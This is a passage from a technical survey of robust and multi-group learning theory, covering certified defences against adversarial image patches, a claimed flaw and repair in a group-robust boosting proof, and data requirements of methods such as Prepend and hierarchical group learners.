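(1 if the vote is wrong on z, otherwise 0) ≤ 2 × s(z)

Taking the worst alteration of each training example and averaging over the examples turns the left side into the robust loss of the vote. The right side becomes twice the error that the attacker can force on a random draw, and the game limits that error to OPT + 2√(ln k / T). With T as in the theorem, doubling the square-root term gives about 0.7ε. The rest of ε covers the difference between the training data and new data.

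Three rules and three examples are enough to see a vote do worse than its members:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | wrong | wrong | right | 2/3 |
| Rule B | right | wrong | wrong | 2/3 |
| Rule C | wrong | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| Majority vote | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

With more rules, the vote's error can approach twice the average error. If 51 of 101 rules are wrong on each example, the average error is 50.5% and the vote's error is 100%. The vote can also be worse than the average rule when error rates are low. Adding 27 examples that all three rules get right lowers their average error to 6.7%, but the vote's error is 10%, still 1.5 times as large.

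### What the theorem is worth in practice

With k = 666 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 20,800 rounds, each of which is a complete training run. Doubling k adds only about 2,200 rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of k. Masks replace patches mainly because the learner has to store and update a weight for every alteration. Halving ε takes four times as many rounds and about 16 times as many examples. These are worst-case figures, and the threshold example needed only three rounds.

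The factor of two in Theorem 1 is a bigger limitation. The best ImageNet network of Xiang and colleagues has a robust loss of 37.9% against pairs of masks, so the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if some network in the same class had a robust loss below about 19%. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. The theorem also assumes that ERM finds the best rule for the given weights, which neural-network training can't guarantee.

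Ahmadi and colleagues do not recommend the method for neural networks. They call it a "theoretical proof-of-concept" and doubt that networks flexible enough to fit almost anything would gain from combining many rules.

Saha and colleagues use a similar idea in a method that needs less computation. For each training image, they look for the pair of masks that most degrades the network's prediction, and train on that pair instead of a random one. Trying all 666 pairs would take too long, so they find the worst single mask and then the worst mask to add to it, which takes 71 evaluations. On ImageNet, this raised the certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. The method has no guarantee like Theorem 1, but the result is good evidence that training on average alterations produces a less robust network than is possible.

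### Certified patch defences in 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with one label. More recent work tries to reduce the computation such defences need or to extend their provable guarantees.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masks, arranged so that six masks hide any given patch. If the predicted labels for the masked copies of an image disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

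The two figures are probably not comparable. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that counting labels recovers the right label. Suppose the six copies without the patch and one copy where it still shows all get the right label. That label then appears seven times, so the rule about six does not apply, and the attacker wins if most of the other copies share a wrong label. The saving in computation is also doubtful. For the patch and mask sizes in this test, their formula gives 1,176 masked copies per image, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when the copies agree and at most about 1,300 when they don't.

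The certificates of Xiang and colleagues apply to clean test images with known labels, but after deployment an operator would like to know whether the answer on an incoming image is safe, even if the image already carries a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking defences can't certify such an image once the patch has changed the undefended classifier's answer, although they can often recover the right label. Their own method checks combinations of up to four masks and assumes that the image carries at most one patch.

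They attacked ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the pictures on which the attack fooled the undefended network, the new method returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, certified none of them. On clean images, the new method certified 57.8% against PatchCURE's 63.5%, and the gap widened with 32-pixel patches, to 39.5% against 53.4%.

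Other defences guarantee only that they will detect a harmful patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to some images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. Detection is easier to certify than recovery, but an attacker can trigger a detection at will, a serious drawback for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

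*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also applies double masking to robotics. A robot's movements are continuous, so the masked copies almost never produce identical movements. *CertVLA* therefore accepts a movement if adding any second mask changes it by no more than a tolerance, which is set using runs without an attack.

Certified accuracy and the bound in Theorem 1 are both averages over all examples, so neither protects a small group.

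## Adding a second loop so that every group is protected

Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on an average with a self-driving car whose vision system has a robust error of 1%. Over an hour's drive, that comes to 36 seconds of errors. The car can probably cope if the errors are spread out, but 36 consecutive seconds could be disastrous, so the researchers would treat neighbouring video frames as a group. When the groups are people, the concern is an attacker who targets one demographic.

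Their Algorithm 2 puts a second loop around the inner algorithm. The inner loop shifts weight between altered versions of the same example, and the outer loop shifts weight between groups.

### How the outer loop works

Suppose the training examples fall into G groups that do not overlap. Every group starts with a weight of 1/G, whatever its size. The method then repeats four steps for T rounds:

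1. Divide each group's weight equally among its examples, so that an example in a group with weight P and n members gets P/n.
2. Run the inner algorithm with these weights for R rounds. The majority vote of its R rules is this round's classifier.
3. Measure that classifier's robust loss in each group of the training data.
4. Multiply each group's weight by 1 − δ × (1 − its robust loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

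Step 4 takes the most weight from the groups that the latest classifier serves best. The stated numbers of rounds are

T = 9 ln G / ε² and R = 36 ln k / ε²

and the step size δ is √(ln G / T), which equals ε/3. The final classifier is a majority vote of the T classifiers, each of which is itself a vote of R rules.

In the earlier two-threshold example under attack, group A is nine times as large as group B and the shared benchmark is 12%. Equal group weights make each member of B count nine times as much as each member of A, so every threshold from 0.42 to 0.58 has the same weighted robust loss. Suppose the inner algorithm finds the best threshold for its weights and returns the lowest one when several tie. In the first round it returns 0.42, where the robust loss is 4% in A and 20% in B. With ε = 0.1, step 4 changes the weights to 49.9% for A and 50.1% for B, which is enough to make 0.58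 the best threshold in the second round. The two losses swap, the weights become equal again, and the loop keeps alternating between the two thresholds.

Over many rounds, each group's average robust loss is 12%, which matches the shared benchmark, but the final vote does worse for one group. Half of the classifiers answer "yes" at 0.42 and above, and the other half at 0.58 and above, so however the builder breaks ties, the vote has a robust loss of 4% in one group and 20% in the other. A single threshold of 0.5 would give both groups 12%, so the extra loss comes from voting, not from ignoring group membership.

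### Where the group labels go

The method uses group labels only to set weights and to sort the mistakes on the training data. ERM takes weighted examples and returns a function of x alone. The final classifier is a vote of such functions, so it also depends only on x and does not need group membership at prediction time.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of outer loop, without an attacker, in *Minimax Group Fairness*. They name not reading group membership at prediction time as a main advantage over training a separate model for each group. Weighting training examples by group still raises legal doubts.

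Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the description x determines the group, but it often doesn't determine a person's recorded race or sex. Their analysis can still cover recorded groups if the builder adds the recorded group to the description, allows only rules that ignore it, and assumes that the attacker can't change it. The enlarged description then determines the group, and the hypothesis class is no more flexible than before. The same method covers groups defined partly by the correct label, such as "waterbirds on land".

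### Groups that overlap

When groups overlap, Ahmadi and colleagues give each group its own copy of every example in it, which makes the groups disjoint. A classifier is robust on either all copies of an example or none of them, so a guarantee for the disjoint groups also holds for the original ones.

Copying can multiply the size of the dataset by the number of groups. It is equivalent to keep one copy and add up the weights:

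weight of an example = sum, over the groups it belongs to, of (group's weight / number of examples in the group)

Suppose the groups are 400 women and 100 people over 60, and each group has a weight of ½, split equally among its members. A younger woman gets 0.00125, a man over 60 gets 0.005, and a woman over 60 gets both shares, or 0.00625. A younger man belongs to neither group, so he gets zero and has no effect on training. The list of groups should therefore cover everyone, for example by including the whole population as a group.

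Listing women and people over 60 as separate groups does not protect women over 60 in particular. In the police face-search test, the false positive rate was much higher for Black women than for Black people overall. Adding such intersections to the list adds few outer rounds, because T grows with the logarithm of G. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and four age bands give 90 groups, including those that leave one or more attributes open. Ninety groups take about twice as many outer rounds as 10. The greater difficulty is that some of the 90 groups will be very small.

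### What the theorems state

The table gives the four main results of Ahmadi and colleagues. OPT is the shared benchmark computed on the training data, and γ is the group's share of the population.

| Theorem | Classifier | Data | Upper bound on each group's robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Average over the T classifiers | Training | OPT + ε |
| 10 | One vote of the T classifiers | Training | 2(OPT + ε) |
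| 12 | Average over the T classifiers | New | (1 + ε/γ)(OPT + ε) + ε/γ |
| 13 | One vote of the T classifiers | New | (1 + ε/γ) × 2(OPT + ε) + ε/γ |

Theorem 10 follows from Theorem 8 by counting. Suppose a group has 500 examples, there are 100 classifiers, and their average robust loss in the group is 5%. Together, the classifiers fail on 2,500 classifier-example pairs. The vote can fail on an example only if at least 50 classifiers fail on it, so the vote fails on at most 50 examples, or 10% of the group.

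Theorems 8 and 12 describe a system that draws one of the T classifiers at random for each prediction. Drawing one classifier and keeping it is much riskier. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows this for ordinary error with an example that has one rule per group, where each rule is wrong on everyone in its group and right on everyone else. With 10 groups, a fresh draw for each prediction gives every group an expected error of 10%, while any single rule has a worst-group error of 100%. A majority vote of the 10 rules makes no mistakes, so voting can also help.

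A drawback of fresh draws is that the same person can get different answers on different days. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) lists a fixed answer for the same patient among the properties such a method should have.

### A gap in the proof

Theorem 8 depends on Lemma 6, which connects the two loops. The lemma states that the classifier from each outer round has an average robust loss of at most OPT + ε, with the groups weighted by their current weights. That classifier is a majority vote, but the proof replaces its robust loss with the average error of the R rules in the vote, as if the vote could never do worse than its members.

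The proof of Theorem 1 includes a factor of two for the same replacement. With one group, the two results would apply to the same classifier, but Lemma 6 would give a bound of OPT + ε and Theorem 1 a bound of 2 × OPT + ε. The step is the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2024 published version, and the proceedings entry for Ahmadi and colleagues lists no correction. Nobody appears to have raised the problem in print, but a small counterexample is enough to check it.

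In the earlier table, a vote does worse than the three rules it combines. Rule A is wrong on examples 1 and 2, rule B on 2 and 3, and rule C on 1 and 3. Suppose we add 27 easy examples that all three rules get right, and every example has two allowed versions. Each rule still fails on its two hard examples, but only on the first version of each. Each rule then has a robust loss of 2 in 30, or 6.7%, so OPT is 6.7%.

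The inner algorithm starts with all three rules tied. Suppose ERM settles ties alphabetically:

- In round 1 it returns A, and the first versions of examples 1 and 2 gain weight.
- In round 2, B and C tie for the lowest weighted error, so it returns B, and the first versions of examples 2 and 3 gain weight.
- In round 3, C alone has the lowest weighted error. After this round the three hard examples have equal weights again and the cycle repeats.

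Each rule ends up with about a third of the votes. On the first version of every hard example, two thirds of the votes are wrong, so the vote's robust loss is 3 in 30, or 10%. This is above the limit in Lemma 6, which is 7.7% for ε = 0.01.

Theorem 8 fails as well. Suppose there are two groups, each with its own copy of these 30 examples. The groups always have equal losses, so their weights never change, and every outer round produces a classifier with a robust loss of 10% in both groups. The average over the rounds is 10%, above the 7.7% that the theorem allows. Theorem 12 has the same fault because it builds on Theorem 8.

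The example invalidates the proof of Theorem 10 but does not contradict the theorem itself, whose limit here is 15.3%. With the missing factor of two restored, the argument supports only a limit of 2 × OPT + 4ε/3 for the average over the T classifiers. The second vote doubles this to 4 × OPT + 8ε/3.

### Repairing the algorithm

To recover the bound in Theorem 10, the method should vote only at the end and, until then, evaluate each group by the average error of the inner rules.

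In each outer round, the repaired method finds, for each example, the alteration that fools the largest share of that round's R rules. It averages this share over the examples in group j to get a_j, which replaces the robust loss in step 4. After the last round, it takes one majority vote over all T × R rules instead of voting within each round and then across rounds.

The proof has four steps:

1. The guarantee of the inner algorithm holds for the average error of its rules, with any weights on the examples. In each round it keeps the weighted average of the a_j at or below OPT + ε/3.
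2. The outer loop adds at most 2ε/3, so every group's a_j, averaged over the rounds, is at most OPT + ε.
3. Against all T × R rules together, the attacker has to settle on one alteration of each example. This can't fool more rules than choosing the best alteration for each round separately. So in every group, the share of all the rules that the worst alteration fools is at most OPT + ε on average.
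4. The vote can be wrong only where at least half of the rules are, so its robust loss in every group is at most 2(OPT + ε).

The repair needs no extra ERM calls. The new vote combines the same number of rules as the old one, so essentially the same argument proves the bound in Theorem 13 for new data.

The builder can also draw one of the T × R rules at random for each prediction. By step 3, each group's expected loss on the training data is then at most OPT + ε, provided that the attacker must choose the alteration before the draw. Feige and colleagues make the same assumption. It is reasonable for a printed patch stuck on a road sign, but poor for a website that accepts repeated attempts. If an altered image fools 10% of the rules, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

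### Whether a fixed classifier can avoid the factor of two

Larsen and colleagues studied this question for ordinary error, which is robust loss with no alterations. They proved that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient algorithm can always find a fixed classifier with a worst-group error of at most OPT + ε. This holds even if ERM is fast and the learner knows every group's true distribution. This result rules out a simple majority vote as a general way to reach OPT + ε.

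The proof uses pairs of groups that contain the same inputs with opposite labels. Flipping a coin for every input gives each group an expected error of 50%. A fixed classifier can match this only if it answers "yes" on exactly half of the inputs in every pair. When many pairs have overlapping inputs, even telling whether such a classifier exists is a hard combinatorial problem.

The difficulty arises when groups have conflicting correct labels at the same x. If the chance of a "yes" at each x is the same for every group, Larsen and colleagues can turn a random mixture of rules into a fixed classifier with a worst-group error of at most OPT + ε. For inputs that are common in the training data and have a clear majority label, their algorithm stores that label. For every other input, it draws one rule from the mixture and permanently uses that rule's answer. Each draw has little effect on any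 group's error, so the random variation averages out.

The formal model of Ahmadi and colleagues meets this condition because x determines the group. A builder who faces no attacker and whose features reveal the group could therefore avoid the factor of two. If race is recorded in a file but x contains only weak proxies for it, the labels may conflict and the hardness result can apply.

An attacker can defeat this way of fixing the answers. Suppose each of an image's 100 alterations fools 10% of the rules. If the builder fixes the answer to each alteration by a separate draw, the chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A majority vote would get all 100 right. The vote, with its factor of two, therefore still seems to be the practical choice for robust loss.

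Larsen and colleagues cite a lower bound for the setting with no attacker. Picking a single rule from the hypothesis class can require a number of examples proportional to the number of groups times the VC dimension, whereas methods that combine rules need only the sum of the two, up to logarithmic factors. For 10 groups and a VC dimension of 50, that is 500 against 60, before dividing both by ε².

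### The cost in training runs

With 10 groups, 100 alterations per example and ε = 0.1, Algorithm 2 takes 2,073 outer rounds of 16,579 inner rounds each, or about 34 million ERM calls. At one second per call, training would take 13 months. The number of calls is

324 × ln G × ln k / ε⁴

so halving ε multiplies it by 16. Most of the cost comes from defending against the attacker, as a comparison with methods that assume none shows:

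| Method, with 10 groups and ε = 0.1 | Attacker | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2, k = 100 | Yes | 34 million |
| Algorithm 2, k = 666, as for pairs of masks | Yes | 48 million |
| Diana and colleagues, lowest worst-group error | No | 115 |
| Diana and colleagues, lowest average error under a cap | No | 360,000 |
| Okoroafor, groups that do not overlap | No | 20 |

Diana and colleagues' first method needs only one ERM call per outer round, and ln G / (2ε²) rounds are enough. Their second method minimises the average error while keeping every group's error below a limit the builder sets. In the threshold example without an attacker, a limit of 15% gives the compromise threshold of 0.45. Both methods produce random mixtures of models. Okoroafor's method needs at most 2/ε calls when the groups do not overlap. It competes with the stronger per-group benchmark, but its predictor uses group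 membership.

These are worst-case numbers. The perturbation set is small enough to list, so the builder of a robust classifier can measure the current vote's robust loss in each group after every round and stop once it is low enough in all of them.

Using the finished classifier also takes a lot of computation if every prediction requires 34 million rules. Feige and colleagues show that a small random sample of rules can replace a large mixture, though sampling does not shorten training. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples with 100 alterations each. By a standard bound on sampling error, if about 3,700 rules are drawn at random, there is a 99% probability that the share of wrong rules rises by less than 5 percentage points on every one of the million alterations. The sample's vote can then be wrong only where at least 45% of the original rules are wrong, so the factor of two rises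 to 2.2.

### The cost for small groups

In Theorems 12 and 13, the term ε/γ makes the guarantee weaker for small groups. With ε = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5% of the population, it adds 20 percentage points to the bound. If the benchmark OPT is 5%, twice that is 10%, but Theorem 13 guarantees only 34.4%. Both theorems use the benchmark for the training data, and Ahmadi and colleagues add another term of the same kind to convert it into the benchmark for the whole population.

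The penalty arises because the proof estimates how often an example belongs to the group and the classifier is not robust on it. An error of one percentage point in this frequency becomes 20 points after division by the group's 5% share. Okoroafor's main bound has the same penalty. Removing it takes 1/γ² times as much data in general, or 400 times as much for this group. If each person belongs to only a few groups, 1/γ times as much is enough, or 20 times. ERM would need the same increase to learn about that one group.

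Diana and colleagues avoid the division by analysing each group separately. Their uncertainty about a group shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from that group. If the uncertainty is 1 point for the whole sample, it should be about 4.5 points for a group with a twentieth of the examples, since √20 is about 4.5. The same reasoning applies to robust loss when the list of groups is finite, so much of the 20 points probably comes from the method of proof rather than a real disadvantage. Only more examples from the group could reduce the remaining 4.5 points.

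Theorem 13 also requires much more data overall than Theorem 12. The leading term in its sample size is vc(H) × ln G × (ln k)² / ε⁶, compared with vc(H) × (ln k)² / ε⁴ in Theorem 12. For thresholds, with 10 groups, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 49 million examples for Theorem 13 and 212,000 for Theorem 12, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Theorem 13 requires more because a vote across all the outer rounds is a more flexible classifier than the vote from a single round, so it could more easily fit the training data by chance.

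The ε in the penalty can differ from the ε that sets the number of rounds. The penalty depends on sampling error, so a builder can reduce the penalty by collecting more data, without changing the number of rounds. Using ε = 0.01 everywhere would raise the number of ERM calls from 34 million to 340 billion.

### Why this is not a recipe for neural networks

The two-loop method and the inner loop alone are both proofs of concept, and Ahmadi and colleagues' caution about neural networks applies to both. Both also depend on an ERM that finds the best rule for any weights. Diana and colleagues had one for their linear regression experiments, but for classification they had to use approximate training methods, to which the guarantees do not apply.

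The outer loop can also fail if the network fits its training data too well. If the network makes almost no mistakes on the altered training pictures, as the Waterbirds network did on the unaltered ones, every group's robust loss is close to zero. Step 4 then multiplies all the weights by nearly the same factor, so they stay almost equal, and the loop can't detect which group the network will do badly on when it classifies new pictures.

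## What robust methods gain when they may read membership

If a classifier can read group membership, its builder can aim for the per-group benchmark, which is the loss of the best rule for each group alone. When the groups don't overlap, this takes no new algorithm, because the builder can train one rule per group and use each person's group to choose the rule. Rothblum and Yona point out that the problem becomes hard when groups overlap. A woman over 60, for example, belongs to two groups, and the best rules for those groups may give different predictions for her.

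### Which losses allow it

Rothblum and Yona first ask whether a suitable predictor exists, even for a learner with unlimited data. They call a loss compatible if, for every population, hypothesis class and collection of groups, some predictor has a loss of at most OPT_g + ε in every group g. The predictor may come from outside the hypothesis class.

Ordinary error is compatible because predicting the more likely label at every x gives every group the lowest error any predictor could give it. This holds because a group in this theory is a set of inputs, so two people with the same description x always belong to the same groups.

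A loss can fail the condition when the best answer for one person depends on the answers other people get. In Rothblum and Yona's example, the loss combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently. Groups S and T overlap. The people in the overlap should get a "yes" and the rest of S a "no", but the similarity measure counts everyone in S as alike. If the penalty is large enough, S does best when all its members get a "no", while T does best when the people in the overlap get a "yes", so no single predictor is best for both groups.

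They also prove a partial converse. If each person has a unique best prediction, a loss is compatible exactly when that prediction depends only on x and the chance of a "yes" at x. For any such loss that can be estimated reliably from a sample, they give a learning algorithm that needs an amount of data growing only with the logarithm of the number of groups and rules.

### The Prepend algorithm

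Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, gave a much simpler algorithm called Prepend. It builds a decision list, a series of lines of the form "if the case is in group g, use rule h". The first line that fits a case decides it. The builder sets a tolerance for each group, which is the excess error they will accept there, and the algorithm does the rest:

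1. Run ERM on everyone. The resulting rule becomes the last line of the list and covers anyone whom no other line covers.
2. For every pair of a group g and a rule h, compute how far h's error in g is below the current list's error in g, and subtract g's tolerance.
3. If the largest result is zero or more, put "if in g, use h" at the front of the list and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

When the algorithm stops, no rule in the class beats the list by the tolerance or more in any group of the training data.

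In the two-threshold example, group A (90% of people) deserves a "yes" from x = 0.4 and group B from x = 0.6. ERM returns the threshold 0.4, which is wrong for 20% of B. With a tolerance of 5 points, Prepend finds that the threshold 0.6 would remove all of B's errors, and it adds one line:

- If in B, answer "yes" when x ≥ 0.6.
- Otherwise, answer "yes" when x ≥ 0.4.

This list makes no mistakes, whereas every group-blind classifier errs on at least 10% of one group. The entire gain comes from the condition "if in B". Because x has the same distribution in both groups, the classifier can't infer membership in B from x and needs a record of it.

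Prepend always stops because every new line lowers the overall error. A line changes predictions only inside its own group, so the drop is at least the group's share of the population times its tolerance. For B, that is 10% of 5 points, or 0.5 points. The list starts from ERM, whose overall error is 2%, so it can gain at most four lines.

When groups overlap, a new line for one group can temporarily harm another. Suppose the groups are women and people over 60, and there are 30 younger women, 20 women over 60 and 30 men over 60. All the women deserve a "yes" and all the men a "no", but the only available rules are "yes to everyone" and "no to everyone".

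ERM predicts "yes" for everyone, which is wrong for 60% of people over 60. Predicting "no" would be wrong for only 40% of them, so Prepend adds the rule "if over 60, predict no". That rule is wrong for women over 60, who are 40% of all women, so Prepend puts "if a woman, predict yes" in front of it. The finished list makes no mistakes, so it beats the 40% error benchmark for people over 60.

The order of the lines matters, since reversing the two lines would give 40% of women the wrong answer. Tosh and Hsu show that no formula can find a good order from just the size of each group and the error of each rule in each group. Two populations can have the same sizes and errors and still need different lists.

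### Using less data

Tosh and Hsu's bound for Prepend requires on the order of 1/(ε³γ²) examples to guarantee an excess error of at most ε in every group with a share of at least γ. For ε = γ = 0.1, the constants alone bring this to more than 4 billion examples. Such worst-case constants are usually far too pessimistic, so the exponents are more useful for comparing methods. Halving ε takes 8 times as much data with Prepend and, by Tosh and Hsu's calculation, 256 times as much with Rothblum and Yona's algorithm. ERM on a single group would need only 4 times as much.

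Tosh and Hsu's second method matches the rate of ERM on a single group, up to a logarithmic factor. It treats every pair of a group and a rule as an expert that is "awake" only for members of that group. As it processes the training examples in turn, it gives more weight to experts that do well while awake. To classify a new case, it picks a random stage of training, draws an awake expert according to the weights at that stage, and uses that expert's rule. The drawbacks are that the answers are random and that the learner must store a weight for every pair, which is impossible for a large hypothesis class.

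Their third method applies when every group has a rule that makes no mistakes on it (group realizability). The learner runs ERM on each group separately, and a new case gets the majority vote of the rules for the groups it belongs to. Halving ε then only doubles the data needed. Tosh and Hsu show that the method can fail without group realizability. In their example with three groups and two rules, any such vote has an error rate more than 25 percentage points above some group's benchmark.

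All three methods check group membership at prediction time, as does a list-building algorithm that Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth published in 2022. Okoroafor describes this algorithm as closely related to Prepend, with a similar data requirement.

#### Nested groups and census data

In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) get the better rate with a simple, deterministic predictor. They require any two groups to be either separate or nested, as when a builder divides people by race, then each race by sex, then each of those groups by age. The groups then form a tree with the whole population at the top.

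Their algorithm trains a rule for each group on that group's own examples and works down the tree. Each group inherits its parent's rule unless its own rule is better by a set margin, which is larger for smaller groups. The margin keeps the algorithm from choosing a small group's own rule when that rule was trained on too few examples. The finished tree classifies each person with the rule assigned to the smallest group that contains them.

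The theorem's margin is too large to use as stated. With 10 groups, 100 rules and a 5% chance of failure, a group would need about 610,000 examples before an improvement of 10 percentage points exceeded the margin. A builder would have to choose a smaller margin by testing.

Deng and Hsu compared the algorithm with Prepend and ERM on twelve datasets from the US Census. The tasks were to predict whether people had a job, earned more than $50,000 or had public health insurance. Nine of the datasets covered New York, California or Florida, and three combined data from 18 states. The algorithm's tree was at least as accurate as Prepend for almost every group.

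Results on two of the Californian datasets suggest why. On the employment dataset, both methods mostly used rules for the smallest groups, performed about equally well, and beat ERM for most groups. On the income dataset, the tree often kept a rule trained on a larger group, while Prepend switched to rules for small groups with too few examples and did worse on new data.

The improvement over ERM was largest for simple models such as shallow decision trees, and much smaller for random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. A flexible model may already learn most of what a separate rule for each group would add. But these experiments don't measure how much a model loses when it can't use group membership, because a model trained on everyone may still use race and sex as inputs.

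The finished tree must read membership in every group on the path to a prediction. Deng and Hsu acknowledge that protected attributes may be unavailable for legal or privacy reasons, in training as well as at prediction.

#### Results from 2026

Okoroafor showed that multi-group learning needs on the order of (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the classes of groups and rules. Both classes may be infinite. Under mild conditions on the classes, no learner can succeed with much less data, even with unlimited computing power. Here ε is a group's excess error multiplied by the group's share, so guaranteeing the same excess error for a smaller group requires a smaller ε.

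The algorithm needs only ERM, though in an unusual form that picks a group and a rule together. Its predictor stores many such pairs. For a new case, it randomly picks a stored pair whose group contains the case and returns that rule's answer.

Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can in general build this joint ERM from separate ones for groups and for rules, for example by improving the group and the rule in turn. The joint problem can encode the task of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, which is known to be hard.

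The joint ERM is unnecessary when each person belongs to only a few groups and the builder can list those groups. With race, sex and age band, everyone belongs to eight groups: the whole population, three defined by one attribute, three by two, and one by all three. The learner ignores the rarest groups, trains one rule for each of the others, and combines the rules the way Tosh and Hsu combine their experts. For ε = 0.1, this takes at most 160 ordinary ERM calls.

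Other recent work assumes group realizability. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), the learner runs ERM over all functions that agree, within each group, with some rule in the hypothesis class. The guarantee holds with high probability for each group separately, but not for all of them at once. This suits a builder who knows that a single group will matter later but doesn't know which one. Okoroafor notes that this form of ERM is computationally hard.

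Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, found the tightest bounds so far. If the group is fixed before the learner sees any data, the average error in that group falls in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. The error bound for all groups at once is larger by a factor of log n in general, and their lower bound shows that this factor is unavoidable. In both papers, the groups determine which functions the learner may choose from, so the predictions depend on membership even if the predictor contains no explicit test for it.

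These results assume that the examples are a random sample from a population, and when groups overlap, they can fail without that assumption. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, let an adversary choose the n cases instead. The learner receives all the cases, the groups, and every label except that of one case picked at random, which it must predict. If the groups are disjoint, protecting all of them still adds no error. But with 5,000 cases and 100 overlapping groups, the error rate in some group can be 49.5 times what a learner designed for that group alone could achieve. With random data and group realizability, the corresponding factor grows at most with the square of log n, however many groups there are.

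### The guarantees compared

The table shows how much data each method needs for an excess loss of at most ε in every group with a share of at least γ. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the classes. "Built in" means the predictions depend on membership without a separate test. Rothblum and Yona's predictor counts as built in because in the two-threshold example it can reach the benchmark only by giving different answers to members of A and B with the same x.

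| Method | Benchmark | Factor | Loss covered | Data needed | Membership at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues, repaired version with one vote | Shared | 2 | Robust | 1/(ε⁶γ²) | No |
| Random mixtures of rules, described by Larsen and colleagues | Shared | 1 | Ordinary error | 1/ε², if the learner can choose how many examples to draw from each group | No |
| Rothblum and Yona | Per-group | 1 | Any compatible loss that a sample can estimate | 1/(ε⁸γ) | Built in |
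| Tosh and Hsu, Prepend | Per-group | 1 | Any bounded loss averaged over examples | 1/(ε³γ²) | Yes |
| Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth | Per-group | 1 | As for Prepend | Similar to Prepend | Yes |
| Tosh and Hsu, random experts | Per-group | 1 | As for Prepend | 1/(ε²γ) | Yes |
| Tosh and Hsu, vote under group realizability | Per-group, equal to zero | 1 | Ordinary error | 1/(εγ) | Yes |
| Deng and Hsu, nested groups | Per-group | 1 | As for Prepend | 1/(ε²γ) | Yes |
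| Okoroafor, any groups | Per-group | 1 | Any bounded loss on the predicted label | 1/(ε²γ²) | Yes |
| Okoroafor, few groups per person | Per-group | 1 | Any bounded loss on the predicted label | 1/(ε²γ) | Yes |
| Bergam and colleagues, group realizability | Per-group, equal to zero | 1 | Ordinary error | 1/(εγ) | Built in |

None of the methods in the table reaches the per-group benchmark without depending on membership.

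### What "not using" membership means

A group in this theory is a set of inputs, so a program can always work out membership from x. For example, if a lender defined a group as people who have lived at their address for less than two years, Prepend would produce a list that tests address history and never reads a protected attribute. Whether this counts as using membership depends on why the use of membership is restricted.

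Such a list is a good solution when the attribute is unknown at prediction time. It is much more doubtful where the law forbids treating people differently because of race, since a group picked because it tracks race is a proxy for race.

Ahmadi and colleagues use a narrower, technical meaning, in which no step in their finished vote detects a group. How much this restricts the classifier depends on the hypothesis class. If every rule answers "yes" above some value of x, a majority vote of those rules is also a single threshold, so it can't apply different thresholds to A and B. A vote of neural networks can treat the groups differently if the features reveal the group, and its predictions may then match those of one of Prepend's lists exactly. In that case, an auditor who finds no membership test in the program has learned very little and would have to examine the classifier's decisions.

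Removing an attribute can also make the per-group guarantee inapplicable. If x contains neither race nor anything that determines it, a racial group is no longer a set of inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker could exploit this by deleting the features that define a group. The decision-maker could also choose a hypothesis class that contains only bad rules for the group. The group's benchmark would then be poor, and a classifier could meet it while serving the group badly.

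### When the attacker can change the answer to the membership test

Ahmadi and colleagues say that the approaches of Tosh and Hsu and of Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth can also handle robust loss. The groups are defined as sets of original inputs x, but a classifier under attack receives an altered version z. Prepend's guarantee therefore assumes that the classifier can read the group of the original x.

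A recorded attribute that the attacker can't change satisfies this condition. A bank that holds verified dates of birth can safely test age, even if applicants can manipulate other parts of their files.

With such a record and groups that don't overlap, robust training becomes much easier. The builder can run the inner algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues separately on each group, and by their Theorem 1 each group's robust loss is at most 2 × OPT_g + ε. In the two-threshold example under attack, this limit is 8% plus ε for both groups, while the limit based on the shared benchmark is 24%. With 10 groups, 100 alterations per example and ε = 0.1, training takes about 147,000 ERM calls instead of 34 million. However, each group must have enough examples of its own.

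For overlapping groups, the builder can combine this with Prepend by using the inner algorithm to find a robust rule for each group. Each new line still lowers the overall robust loss, so the procedure eventually stops. When it does, every group's robust loss on the training data is at most 2 × OPT_g plus the two tolerances.

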